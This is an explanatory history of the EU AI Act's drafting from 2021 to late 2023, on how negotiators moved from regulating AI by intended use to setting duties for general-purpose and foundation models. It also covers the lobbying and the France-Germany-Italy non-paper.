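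All this requires knowing what the product is for. The proposal defined "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. EU law on medical devices defines the term similarly. The European Commission wanted every high-risk system certified for a specific purpose so that authorities could verify its performance "in concreto" (in the specific case). Accuracy can only be measured for a particular task. For example, a company can measure how often its software misses a tumour on a certain type of scan, and an inspector can repeat the measurement.

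The approach had practical advantages. Companies and national authorities already knew the procedure, and AI inside a machine or medical device could go through the checks the device needed anyway. Responsibility was also clear, at least for simple products, because the provider answered for the purpose it had declared, and anyone who substantially changed that purpose took over the provider's duties.

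### Why the internal market was the legal basis

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they contain no general power to protect people from dangerous technology. The Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws to improve the single market. Some member states were considering their own AI rules, and the Commission argued that companies would then face different requirements in each country. It added Article 16, on data protection, for the restrictions on police use of biometric identification, which have little to do with trade.

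A law based on Article 114 naturally deals with things that people sell, which suited the product-safety approach. But the article also allows bans, including bans based on what a product can do. In *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019), one of the judgments the European Commission cites, the Court of Justice upheld EU restrictions on firearms. These include a general ban on civilians having certain semi-automatic weapons that can fire many rounds without reloading, whatever the owner wants them for.

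The treaties did not force the Commission to ban uses rather than capabilities. But to ban a model capability under Article 114, it would have had to show that national laws on such capabilities differed, or were likely to differ, in ways that would obstruct trade. In 2021 hardly any government was considering laws on model capabilities.

### The options in the impact assessment

The Commission compared five options. The cost figures are its estimates of the maximum total by 2025 and exclude what AI users would spend on human oversight.

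| Option | Cost of meeting the requirements | Cost of verification | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A voluntary label for trustworthy AI | €0 to €3 billion, all voluntary | None | Little legal certainty, because companies could ignore it |
| 2. Separate laws for particular uses | Not estimated | Not estimated | Slow, and likely to produce inconsistent rules |
| 3. One law with binding requirements for high-risk AI | €100–500 million | About €100 million | Burdens limited to where the risks are |
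| 3+. Option 3 with voluntary codes for other AI | €100–500 million, and up to €3 billion if companies volunteer | Slightly above €100 million | Preferred |
| 4. One law with binding requirements for all AI | About €3 billion | €1–3 billion | Disproportionate |

None of these options would have limited how capable an AI system could be. Option 4 came closest to regulating AI as a technology, since it would have imposed the same requirements on every system, however harmless. The Commission estimated that only 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk. Under Option 4, the makers of the rest would also have had to pay for paperwork and testing, and authorities would have had to supervise them. The Commission saw little benefit in this, because most of the additional applications did not depend on public trust.

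These are good reasons not to treat a spam filter like a medical device, but they do not apply to a rule for a handful of very capable models, which would affect few companies and no spam filters. The Commission did not consider this option, so the impact assessment does not explain why use prohibitions would be better than capability prohibitions.

The European Commission probably built the law around uses partly because of the AI that existed then. It described AI as a family of programming techniques suitable for both desirable and harmful uses, and noted that most systems still followed rules written by people. On that view, the danger comes mainly from how people choose to apply AI. To draw up its high-risk list, the Commission started with 132 examples of AI uses collected by the International Organization for Standardization. It judged candidates by ten criteria, including how widely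 a system was in use, or about to be, and whether it had already caused harm or serious concern. By those two criteria, a new ability that nobody had yet used would look less urgent than a flawed recruitment tool.

The Commission also considered having each provider judge whether its system was high-risk, using general criteria in the law. It acknowledged that this could catch dangerous uses missing from its own list. But it decided that companies would face too much uncertainty and expense, so it chose a list of high-risk uses that it could update. For the most capable models, the 2024 Act partly returned to the rejected idea by making providers assess the risks themselves.

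### The four bans of April 2021

Article 5 of the proposal banned four practices:

1. placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" in order to materially distort someone's behaviour, in a way that causes or is likely to cause that person or another physical or psychological harm;
2. doing the same with a system that exploits the vulnerabilities of a specific group, due to age or physical or mental disability, in order to materially distort the behaviour of one of its members, with the same requirement of harm;
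3. doing the same with a system that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to score people's trustworthiness over time from their social behaviour or personality, if the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or that occurs in an unrelated context;
4. using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, except where strictly necessary to search for particular victims of crime, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in serious criminal cases.

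Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, illustrated the first ban with the example of a toy that uses a voice assistant to manipulate a child into doing something dangerous, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable ‘subliminal’ AI systems* (2021) reported.

The Commission had considered and rejected several further bans. It decided that existing consumer and data protection law, together with the planned Digital Services Act, dealt well enough with targeted political advertising and the exploitation of consumers. For predictive policing, welfare decisions and border control, it argued that AI could be useful with proper safeguards, for instance by making less discriminatory decisions than officials do. It therefore preferred to impose requirements on these uses. It rejected a complete ban on biometric identification in public because police might need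 the technology to prevent a terrorist attack. GRC World Forums, a publisher on risk and compliance, noted that the Commission had also dropped an earlier draft's ban on "indiscriminate surveillance".

The remaining practices were those that the Commission regarded as contrary to EU values and that existing law did not cover adequately. The Commission called them "clear red-lines", the term that had disappeared from the ethics guidelines two years earlier. The Parliament and the Council later added to the list.

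### A model with no purpose

The American company OpenAI gave selected developers access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the law. GPT-3 could write essays, answer questions and produce simple computer code without separate training for each task.

Suppose three companies had built products on GPT-3 under the proposed law. One sells software that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Another sells a tool that suggests advertising slogans, which carries no new duties. The third makes Vestager's dangerous toy, which is illegal. All three products contain the same model, but the law can classify each one by its purpose. OpenAI could describe GPT-3's purpose simply as producing text, which is neither on the high-risk list nor a banned practice, so the model itself would face no requirements. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European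 Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that general-purpose AI is hard to place in any of the Act's risk categories because, by definition, it is not limited to a specific purpose.

As the provider of a high-risk system, the recruitment company would have had to show that the training data were suitable and that the system was robust, even though OpenAI had chosen the data and trained the model. The company could have tested its own product, but it could not have repaired a fault in GPT-3. And if the model had a dangerous ability unrelated to recruitment, the company would have had no reason to look for it.

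In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The Commission's 2021 proposal would not have required a developer to delay or stage a release because of a model's abilities.

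Some governments noticed the weakness of relying on a system's purpose. Belgium warned that AI systems "can be repurposed for various uses" in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a collection of comments on the draft. The British law professor Lilian Edwards made a related criticism of the product-safety model in *Expert opinion* (2022). She considered it a mistake to treat AI as a product with one responsible maker. Unlike a toy, which leaves the factory finished, an AI system can keep changing after the sale, and several companies may supply, adapt and operate it.

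### Early objections to the bans

Most early critics of Article 5 thought that it banned too few uses. In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion calling for broader bans. They wanted a general ban, covering shops as well as the police, on AI that automatically recognises people's features, including faces, voices and ways of walking, in publicly accessible spaces. They also asked for bans on sorting people by biometrics into groups such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, on inferring emotions except in special cases such as health care, and on all social scoring, including by companies. They thought the conditions attached to Article 5's bans were so restrictive that the bans might mean little in practice.

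Other critics focused on the ban on manipulation. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that Dignum had co-founded, concluded in *AIA in-depth #2* that the ban was limited to "a very rare and narrow set of practices". It would cover only subliminal techniques, so a company could still manipulate customers in ways they were fully aware of. It would also require physical or psychological harm, so it would not apply if customers only lost money. Anyone enforcing the ban would have to show that the system worked "in order to" distort behaviour, which is difficult when software has simply learned that certain messages keep people online.

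The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, whom Gstrein and colleagues list among the critics of the product-safety approach, published one of the most detailed early analyses. They found the Commission's examples of manipulation far-fetched, including one about an inaudible sound that makes lorry drivers work dangerously long hours. They argued that real manipulation often does harm gradually, as in a controlling relationship, where no single incident may seem serious enough to break the law. They also pointed out that, because the fourth ban covered only use, a European company could still sell live facial recognition systems, including to repressive governments outside the EU.

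The two scholars suspected that the bans had more rhetorical than practical value. They worried more that the proposal might prevent member states from regulating AI that it barely regulated itself. The European Commission saw this as an advantage, and wrote that systems below the high-risk level would in principle be "shielded from unilateral Member States regulations".

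## November 2021 to June 2023: general-purpose models enter the bill

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, companies that supplied AI models to other companies only had to cooperate with the maker of the finished system, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. The Commission had mostly narrow models in mind, each trained for one task, and expected the maker of a high-risk system to get the necessary information from its suppliers.

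GPT-3, a general-purpose model, did not fit a bill that regulated AI by its intended use. To address this, over the next two years the Council proposed extending the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems, and the Parliament proposed separate duties for the underlying models.

### Slovenia leaves general-purpose systems out

Slovenia held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2021 and drafted the first partial rewrite of the bill. The Council's *Progress report* (2021) explains why the draft included a clause on general-purpose AI. A company might build such AI into a high-risk product, and the AI's maker might have little or no influence over whether the product met the law's requirements.

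Slovenia proposed exempting the makers of general-purpose systems. Under its Article 52a, selling or using such a system would not by itself bring the system under the Act. Anyone who put one on the market for a regulated purpose, or built one into a product with such a purpose, would take on the duties of a provider. According to the accompanying recital, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose".

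This made explicit what the Commission's proposal had only implied, so OpenAI would still have had no duties for GPT-3. Several governments already had doubts about how the bill divided responsibility, pointing out that AI supply chains are complex and that it is often unclear where one company's role ends and another's begins.

### France and the Czech Republic bring them in

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach. Its draft of 13 May, *Text de compromis de la présidence* (Council of the EU, 2022), deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c. The new articles covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one, including a pre-trained model that other companies would adapt.

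The provider of such a system would have had to manage its risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and make sure it was accurate, robust and secure. The provider would also have had to assess its own compliance, register the system, monitor it after release and give other companies the information they needed to comply. The draft left out the articles on automatic record-keeping and human oversight, probably because these depend more on the finished product.

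Under the French draft, providers of general-purpose systems had to read "intended purpose" in the high-risk rules as "possible use". A company's duties would therefore have depended partly on what its product could do. But only uses on the high-risk list counted, such as recruitment and grading exams. Helping someone make a pathogen was not on the list, so the draft gave developers little reason to test for that ability.

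Providers could also easily avoid Article 4b by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions. They had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion was invalid if they had sufficient reasons to think that customers might misuse the system. For example, OpenAI could have told customers not to use GPT-3 for recruitment, and authorities who wanted to apply Article 4b would then have had to argue that OpenAI had reason to expect misuse. The draft exempted small and medium-sized companies altogether.

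The Czech Republic held the presidency next. Its September draft, the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), kept this structure but postponed the hardest decisions. The requirements would apply only once the Commission had adopted "implementing acts", detailed rules on which a committee of national representatives votes. The Commission would have 18 months from the Act's entry into force to adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, after a detailed impact assessment. The draft also made the exemption slightly harder to get, since a provider now had to exclude all high-risk uses.

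Industry still objected. BSA, an association of software companies, argued in September 2022 against including general-purpose AI in the Act at all. Euractiv reported in October that the United States government had also lobbied, sending some EU governments a paper that called risk-management duties for general-purpose AI suppliers very burdensome and in some cases impossible to meet.

Leaving the details to implementing acts helped the Council agree, because governments increasingly disagreed about what to require. According to the cover note to the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), they would keep "the final say". The Council settled its position on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT could influence it. The governments' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 18 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December.

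### How ChatGPT changed the Parliament's work

The Parliament was slower, which gave it time to react to ChatGPT. Two of its committees shared the bill under Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. They published a draft report in April 2022, and other members responded with more than 3,000 amendments. The committees were still negotiating when ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023. According to Gstrein and colleagues, this success surprised EU legislators.

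Benifei and Tudorache first proposed adding text generators to the high-risk list. Their 2022 draft listed AI that writes complex text, such as news articles or novels, that readers could mistake for human work, unless a person had reviewed the text and was legally responsible for it. When the two returned to the idea in February 2023, Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, objected that it would classify many harmless activities as high-risk.

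The negotiators then created a separate category for the models themselves, which they called "foundation models", a term Stanford University researchers had introduced in 2021. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition, which covers a model "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. The definition did not depend on how much computing power went into the model or how dangerous it was, so both GPT-4 and a modest university model could qualify.

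Gstrein and colleagues report that Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, described the Parliament's approach as a "holistic value chain" perspective. The Parliament aimed to deal with problems such as bias in a model's language early in development, whatever product later used the model.

*Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), a draft leaked in April 2023, went further than the final text by requiring developers to run "know your business customer" checks, much as banks do. A company that wanted to use a foundation model would have had to give the developer its contact details and proof of identity, and certify that it would obey EU law. The developer would then have checked random samples of customers to see how they were using the model. This would have made developers partly responsible for detecting misuse, but the Parliament dropped the requirement.

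On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

### Article 28b, duty by duty

Article 28b of the European Parliament's adopted text contained the duties for foundation models. They applied whether the provider offered the model on its own, inside a product, as an online service or under an open-source licence. Before release, the provider had to:

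1. identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document any risks it could not remove;
2. use only datasets that it had managed properly, which included checking whether the sources were suitable and looking for bias;
3. achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability (how well people can understand why the model gives an answer), corrigibility (how well they can correct it), safety and cybersecurity;
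4. reduce the model's use of energy and other resources, once there were European standards for this, and make that use measurable;
5. write technical documentation and understandable instructions, so that companies building on the model could meet their own duties;
6. set up a quality management system, meaning internal procedures to ensure and document compliance;
7. register the model in an EU database.

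The provider also had to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years. In the April draft, the database entry included the model's data sources, abilities, limitations, remaining risks and test results, as well as the computing power and time used to train it.

Providers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images or video, had three further duties. They had to follow the Act's transparency rules, so that people would know they were dealing with AI. They had to train and design their models with adequate safeguards against producing illegal content. They also had to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of copyrighted training data.

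The April draft had required independent experts to help assess risks and evaluate the foundation model. The adopted text required only "appropriate" methods, a term nobody had yet defined for these models, and mentioned independent experts just as an example. A company could therefore argue that its own tests were enough.

In *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, the law firm Fieldfisher thought that the May 2023 version would probably have forced models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 off the market if it had been in force. Article 28b resembled a conditional prohibition because it would have barred providers from releasing models that failed its requirements.

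Article 28b set no level of danger at which a provider had to withhold a model. If a developer found that its model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and its safeguards removed only part of this ability, the article required the developer to document the remaining risk. A regulator might have argued that the model was not appropriately safe, but the text did not settle the question, and no authority had to approve the model before release.

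The Parliament also proposed lower penalties for breaking Article 28b than for engaging in a prohibited practice. A company that broke Article 28b could be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The maximum for a prohibited practice was €40 million or 7%.

The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) later compared the two positions and concluded that the Parliament and the Council had similar concerns but had intervened at different points in the supply chain. The Parliament had also put its requirements directly into the law, whereas the Council had left its own to implementing acts. The negotiators did not keep Article 28b in this form.

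### Who should carry the duties?

The main argument for regulating developers was that only they controlled the model. A recital in the April draft cited downstream companies' "lack of control" over a model's development and the resulting imbalance of power. A recruitment company using GPT-3 could not fix a fault in the model, but OpenAI could, and the fix would benefit every company that used it.

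In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, published a brief backed by more than 50 experts and institutions. They argued that many harms come from decisions about data and design made before any customer is involved. They also warned against letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, which the Council's Article 4c more or less allowed.

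The April draft also protected small companies, which could rarely negotiate with a supplier as large as Microsoft or Google. Under its Article 28a, unfair contract terms that a supplier imposed on a small company or start-up would not bind that company. These included terms that passed on the supplier's own fines under the Act.

The companies' main counterargument was that a model's danger depends on how it is used. In its September 2023 comments on Article 28b, Microsoft (2023) asked legislators to recognise that risks are "most often context and use-case specific". It accepted that developers should reduce known risks, but not that they should have to deal with every risk that later applications might present.

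This argument is strong for many uses on the high-risk list. OpenAI cannot tell whether a model will treat job applicants fairly without knowing the jobs, the applicants and what the recruiter does with the results. The argument is much weaker for an ability such as writing malicious software. A developer can test for that before it has any customers, and the customers have little reason to test for it themselves.

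OpenAI had begun lobbying before Article 28b existed. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a seven-page paper, according to documents that Time magazine obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests and published on 20 June 2023. In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could use its capabilities in high-risk ways. OpenAI also asked legislators to drop the amendment that would have put generators of human-like text on the high-risk list, and said the Act's transparency rules would be enough.

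The Parliament dropped that amendment. OpenAI's influence on the decision is hard to judge because members such as Voss had their own objections. OpenAI told Time that it provided the paper because EU policymakers had asked for it.

In London in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the later draft but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later, he said the company had no plans to leave.

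On 30 June more than 150 executives, including some from Siemens, Renault and Airbus, published an open letter against the Parliament's text. They complained that it would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of their use, and that the costs and liability risks could drive innovative companies out of Europe. They wanted the law to state only broad principles and leave a specialised EU body to work out the details and adapt them to new technology. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, helped organise the letter.

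Many of the signatories ran companies that would mainly buy AI rather than develop foundation models, so Article 28b should have helped them by requiring their suppliers to give them better information. But they may have feared that suppliers would raise prices or withdraw from Europe. Tudorache replied that he was convinced most signatories had not read the text carefully and were reacting to a few people with a vested interest.

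### The Stanford study of ten providers

One day after the vote, Rishi Bommasani and three colleagues at Stanford published a study of how well ten providers already complied with the Parliament's draft. They found 22 requirements for foundation models in the text and chose 12 that they could assess from public information. These covered data sources, data governance and copyright; computing power and energy use; the model's capabilities, risks, evaluations and testing; labelling of AI-generated content; the EU countries where the model was available; and documentation for other companies.

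They awarded each provider between 0 and 4 points per requirement, using a written rubric, so the maximum was 48.

| Provider | Model | Points out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience, led by Hugging Face | BLOOM | 36 |
| EleutherAI | GPT-NeoX | 29 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 27 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 25 |
| Cohere | Command | 23 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion v2 | 22 |
| Meta | LLaMA | 21 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 8 |
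| Anthropic | Claude | 7 |
| Aleph Alpha | Luminous | 5 |

Providers that released their models openly tended to describe their data and computing power well. Those that kept control of their models did better at meeting deployment requirements, such as providing documentation for customers. Few providers said anything about the copyright status of their training data, and many did not report their energy use. Providers also rarely explained why they could not reduce certain risks.

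The researchers concluded that providers could feasibly comply with the draft and that most of the improvement would come from disclosing more. This is some evidence against the claim that the law would drive models out of Europe. But they did not assess the other ten requirements, some of which might have been harder to meet, or estimate what compliance would cost.

The scores mostly measured openness, so they are a poor guide to which model was most dangerous. A provider could have earned full marks on risk by describing a serious danger and explaining why it could not be removed. As of June 2023, none of the ten providers had a legal duty to meet these requirements, and the models tested are long out of date.

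### A longer list of banned uses

In the same text, the Parliament greatly expanded Article 5. It added bans on:

- sorting people by biometric data according to sensitive characteristics, such as ethnicity, religion or political orientation;
- predicting that people will commit offences, or commit them again, from profiling;
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping;
- inferring people's emotions in policing, border management, workplaces and education;
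- identifying people remotely by their biometrics in recorded footage of public places, unless a court had authorised it to investigate a specific serious crime.

It also widened the four bans in the Commission's proposal. It extended the ban on subliminal techniques to purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It extended the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups to cover people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation, and the ban on social scoring to cover companies. The Council had also made these last two changes.

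The Parliament and the Council disagreed most about live facial recognition. Pingen (2023), in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, lists real-time biometric identification in public places among the practices the Parliament voted to ban. The Parliament's ban had no exceptions for the police, whereas the Council had kept the Commission's exceptions and adjusted their scope. On the day of the vote, the centre-right European People's Party tried to restore exceptions for finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and pursuing serious criminals, but lost.

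Most of these additions were close to what the data protection authorities had asked for in their joint opinion of June 2021, and civil society groups had campaigned for several of them since before the Commission's proposal. By the time ChatGPT appeared, supporters of use prohibitions had spent years agreeing on their demands and finding allies in the Parliament, while nobody had done comparable work for a ban on model capabilities.

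### No ban or licence for capable models

Neither the April draft nor the adopted text banned foundation models with dangerous capabilities or required a licence to release them. If any of the roughly 3,000 amendments from 2022 proposed such a rule, neither text included it.

The nearest thing to a ban on frontier capabilities was a provision on "large training runs", which the April draft defined as the production of powerful models that need computing resources "above a very high threshold". A new European AI Office would set the threshold, record and monitor known training runs above it, and publish an annual report with policy options. The adopted text kept these tasks, but companies would not have needed permission for such runs, and the AI Office could not have stopped them.

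Members of the Parliament knew that others wanted stronger measures. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. This would have temporarily prohibited capabilities beyond GPT-4's. In May, Altman proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license AI development above a certain level of capability and have the power to withdraw licences.

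Benifei, Tudorache and ten colleagues answered the pause letter in April. They disagreed with some of its more alarmist statements but agreed that very powerful AI needed urgent political attention. They promised rules for foundation models within the Act but did not take up the proposed pause. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen and the American president, Joe Biden, to convene a world summit on principles for controlling such systems.

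## October to December 2023: France, Germany and Italy resist, and a compromise is reached

The Parliament and the Council held their first trilogue on 14 June 2023, immediately after the Parliament's vote. Over the summer they settled less controversial parts of the bill, such as support for innovation. By October they still had not agreed on what to require of developers of general-purpose models, which the Parliament called foundation models.

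Spain, which held the Council presidency, had until the end of December to reach a deal. Belgium would then take over, only a few months before the European elections of June 2024. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) warned that missing the deadline could delay the Act considerably or prevent its adoption. Any large government that disliked the rules for models therefore had strong bargaining power.

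### The three tiers of October

On 17 October, Spain sent the other governments a note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It contained "landing zones" for the next trilogue, including one on foundation models. These were possible compromises not yet drafted as legal text.

A detailed description of this compromise comes from its critics. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) is a joint statement by an association that represents European AI companies and three German firms, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. It describes three tiers:

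1. Providers of all foundation models would document the model and its training, evaluate it on standard tests, and try to make it misbehave, which people in the field call "red-teaming".
2. Providers of "very capable" foundation models would have additional duties, including red-teaming by approved outside testers. The amount of computing power used in training would determine which models were very capable.
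3. A separate tier would cover general-purpose AI systems with large numbers of registered business or retail users.

Computing power here means the total number of basic calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the thresholds under discussion ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The highest is 100,000 times the lowest, so the choice would decide whether the second tier covered a great many models or hardly any. A prominent July 2023 paper had suggested the highest figure as a simple sign that a model might have dangerous capabilities.

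The European AI Forum said it did not oppose tiers but rejected this way of defining them. It argued that computing power has no bearing on a model's risk, that legislators would constantly have to update the threshold, and that companies could easily get around it. The Forum had a good point about updates. Developers were already using better data to train small models that outperformed larger ones, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss more of the models that matter. But the Forum went too far in denying any correlation between computing power and capability. Developers were paying for ever larger training runs because these had generally produced more capable models.

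At the trilogue on 24 October, negotiators agreed on how to classify high-risk systems but not on foundation models. The Parliament had wanted the same basic duties for every foundation model, but according to Taylor Wessing it now conceded that the strictest duties would apply only to the most powerful ones. Most of those came from American companies.

### The breakdown in November

On 5 November Spain presented a draft legal text that would have required all providers of foundation models to document what their models could and could not do, and to show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. Two days later Spain proposed that the Commission alone should enforce certain duties for foundation models, as the law firm Akin Gump's *Further Progress on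 Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports. The Commission could have demanded access to a model to investigate it.

The Parliament and the Council still disagreed about who should define the "most powerful" models. The Council wanted the Commission to define them in secondary legislation, within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself, so that it would have a say in such an important decision.

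That dispute soon became secondary. On 9 November, some governments opposed any rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party. The next day, the Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting with the Spanish presidency because it had no clear negotiating mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act: negotiations in technical trilogue canceled* (2023). Kai Zenner, the adviser to Axel Voss, was among those who left. In *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, he recalled that on that day he would have put the chance of success at 10% at most.

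### The argument of the joint non-paper

On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a two-page non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). Its central claim is that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". The governments argued that the inherent risks lie in how people apply AI systems, so they wanted rules for general-purpose AI systems. They considered binding rules for the underlying models "un-tested norms".

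This was a fair description of the Commission's 2021 proposal, which sorted systems by purpose, but it was less true of the bill in November 2023. A year earlier, all three governments had approved the Council's general approach, which put duties on suppliers of general-purpose systems because of what customers might do with them. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the non-paper a "U-turn", which is a little unfair. The Council's version covered only high-risk uses and left the details for later, so governments could support it without accepting that a model might be dangerous in itself.

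The non-paper gives hardly any reasons for its claim that the risk lies in applications. Microsoft had made a similar argument in its September comments on Article 28b. The reply to both is that every product built on a model may inherit a dangerous ability from it, such as the ability to help an amateur make a pathogen.

The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for models. The codes could follow the principles of the G7's Hiroshima process, in which seven large democracies had just agreed a voluntary code for AI developers. The only mandatory part would be a "model card", a document describing how a model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments' examples of its content, taken from current industry practice, were the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), the intended use, known limitations, studies of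 bias, and the results of security red-teaming.

An "AI governance body" could help write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and did not correct the problem, the EU could create a system of sanctions after analysing the failures and assessing the impact.

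Under these rules, the developer of the model that helps with pathogens might have had to report its red-teaming results, but would have had no clear legal duty to reduce the danger. The governments said the codes should ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse", but they left it to the codes to define what that required and attached no penalty.

The three governments also opposed "a two-tier approach for foundation models" in their paper, but did not explain why. Their opposition is puzzling because two tiers would have put most of the burden on the American companies that European developers were trying to catch up with. The governments may have expected their own companies to reach the upper tier soon.

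### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the governments' motives

Many people at the time attributed the three governments' position to two start-ups developing foundation models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Aleph Alpha had just announced funding commitments of about $500 million. Taylor Wessing wrote that the governments had acted under pressure from these companies, which feared that strict rules would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors.

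According to IAPP, France and Germany argued that the rules would harm domestic companies such as Mistral. Cédric O, the former French digital minister who had helped organise the executives' letter in June, was by then an adviser to Mistral. His role shows that the company had access to people who knew the French government well, but not what anyone asked for or whether the government would otherwise have taken a different view.

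Aleph Alpha's position, recorded in the European AI Forum's statement of 24 October, was stricter than the non-paper in several ways. The signatories proposed that all developers document their models in detail and do internal red-teaming. Developers who also published the model, its risk documentation and a guide for responsible use would have had no further duties. Developers of closed models would have needed regular red-teaming by outside testers before release, a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones, and independent audits organised by the EU's AI Office after release.

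This proposal would have favoured companies that released their models openly, as many European developers did or planned to do. But it included binding checks by outsiders, which the German government refused to support four weeks later. Aleph Alpha may have asked for something different in private, but on the public evidence, the German government did not simply adopt the company's position.

Larger industry groups had used arguments closer to the non-paper's. In a joint statement that autumn, 15 associations led by CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, asked legislators to regulate high-risk applications and "not … the underlying technology as such". This closely resembles the non-paper's argument, but the governments need not have copied it, since "regulate the use, not the technology" was already a common slogan. In October the German and French digital industry associations,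 Bitkom and Numeum (2023), jointly urged the negotiators to keep the risk-based approach.

German officials explained their reasons in *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Inquirer Technology. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, said Europe had to regulate applications rather than technology to play in "the top AI league worldwide". Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economy ministry, said the aim was to use the opportunities of AI and limit its risks. Both statements are consistent with a policy of supporting national companies, but also with a sincere belief that early rules for models would do more harm than good.

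| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| France and Germany wanted to protect domestic developers | Their reported arguments mention Mistral; Wissing spoke of international competition | Documented |
| Aleph Alpha opposed the October definition of very capable models | Joint statement of 24 October | Documented |
| Aleph Alpha opposed all binding duties for models | The same statement proposes several | Contradicted by its public position |
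| Pressure from Mistral and Aleph Alpha caused the governments' change of course | Commentators' accounts and the timing | Alleged |
| Italy acted for a particular company | None | Speculation |

Italy's motives are the hardest to establish. It had no developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha, and its government was due to discuss AI with Germany in Berlin four days after the non-paper appeared. It may have wanted to align with the two largest member states, or to keep the option of building its own models.

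### How others replied

A Parliament official called the non-paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Brando Benifei, one of the two members in charge of the bill, had been more conciliatory three days before the non-paper. He said that leaving the rules for foundation models to later implementing acts might break the deadlock, although he did not want to delegate the decision.

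Spain replied that it appreciated the contribution and would keep trying to reach an agreement. But four governments that represent more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. France, Germany and Italy have almost half the population between them, so they needed only one ally. Table.Media's *AI Act: MPs reject waiver on regulation of foundation models* (2023) concluded that Spain could not expect a qualified majority for binding rules on foundation models. But the Parliament would not accept a law without such rules.

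Researchers, think tanks and civil society groups supported Spain's approach. In a letter quoted in the Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*, they called it a balanced way to regulate foundation models and a refinement of the Parliament's position. On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that people would regard a weakened or failed Act as a "historic failure".

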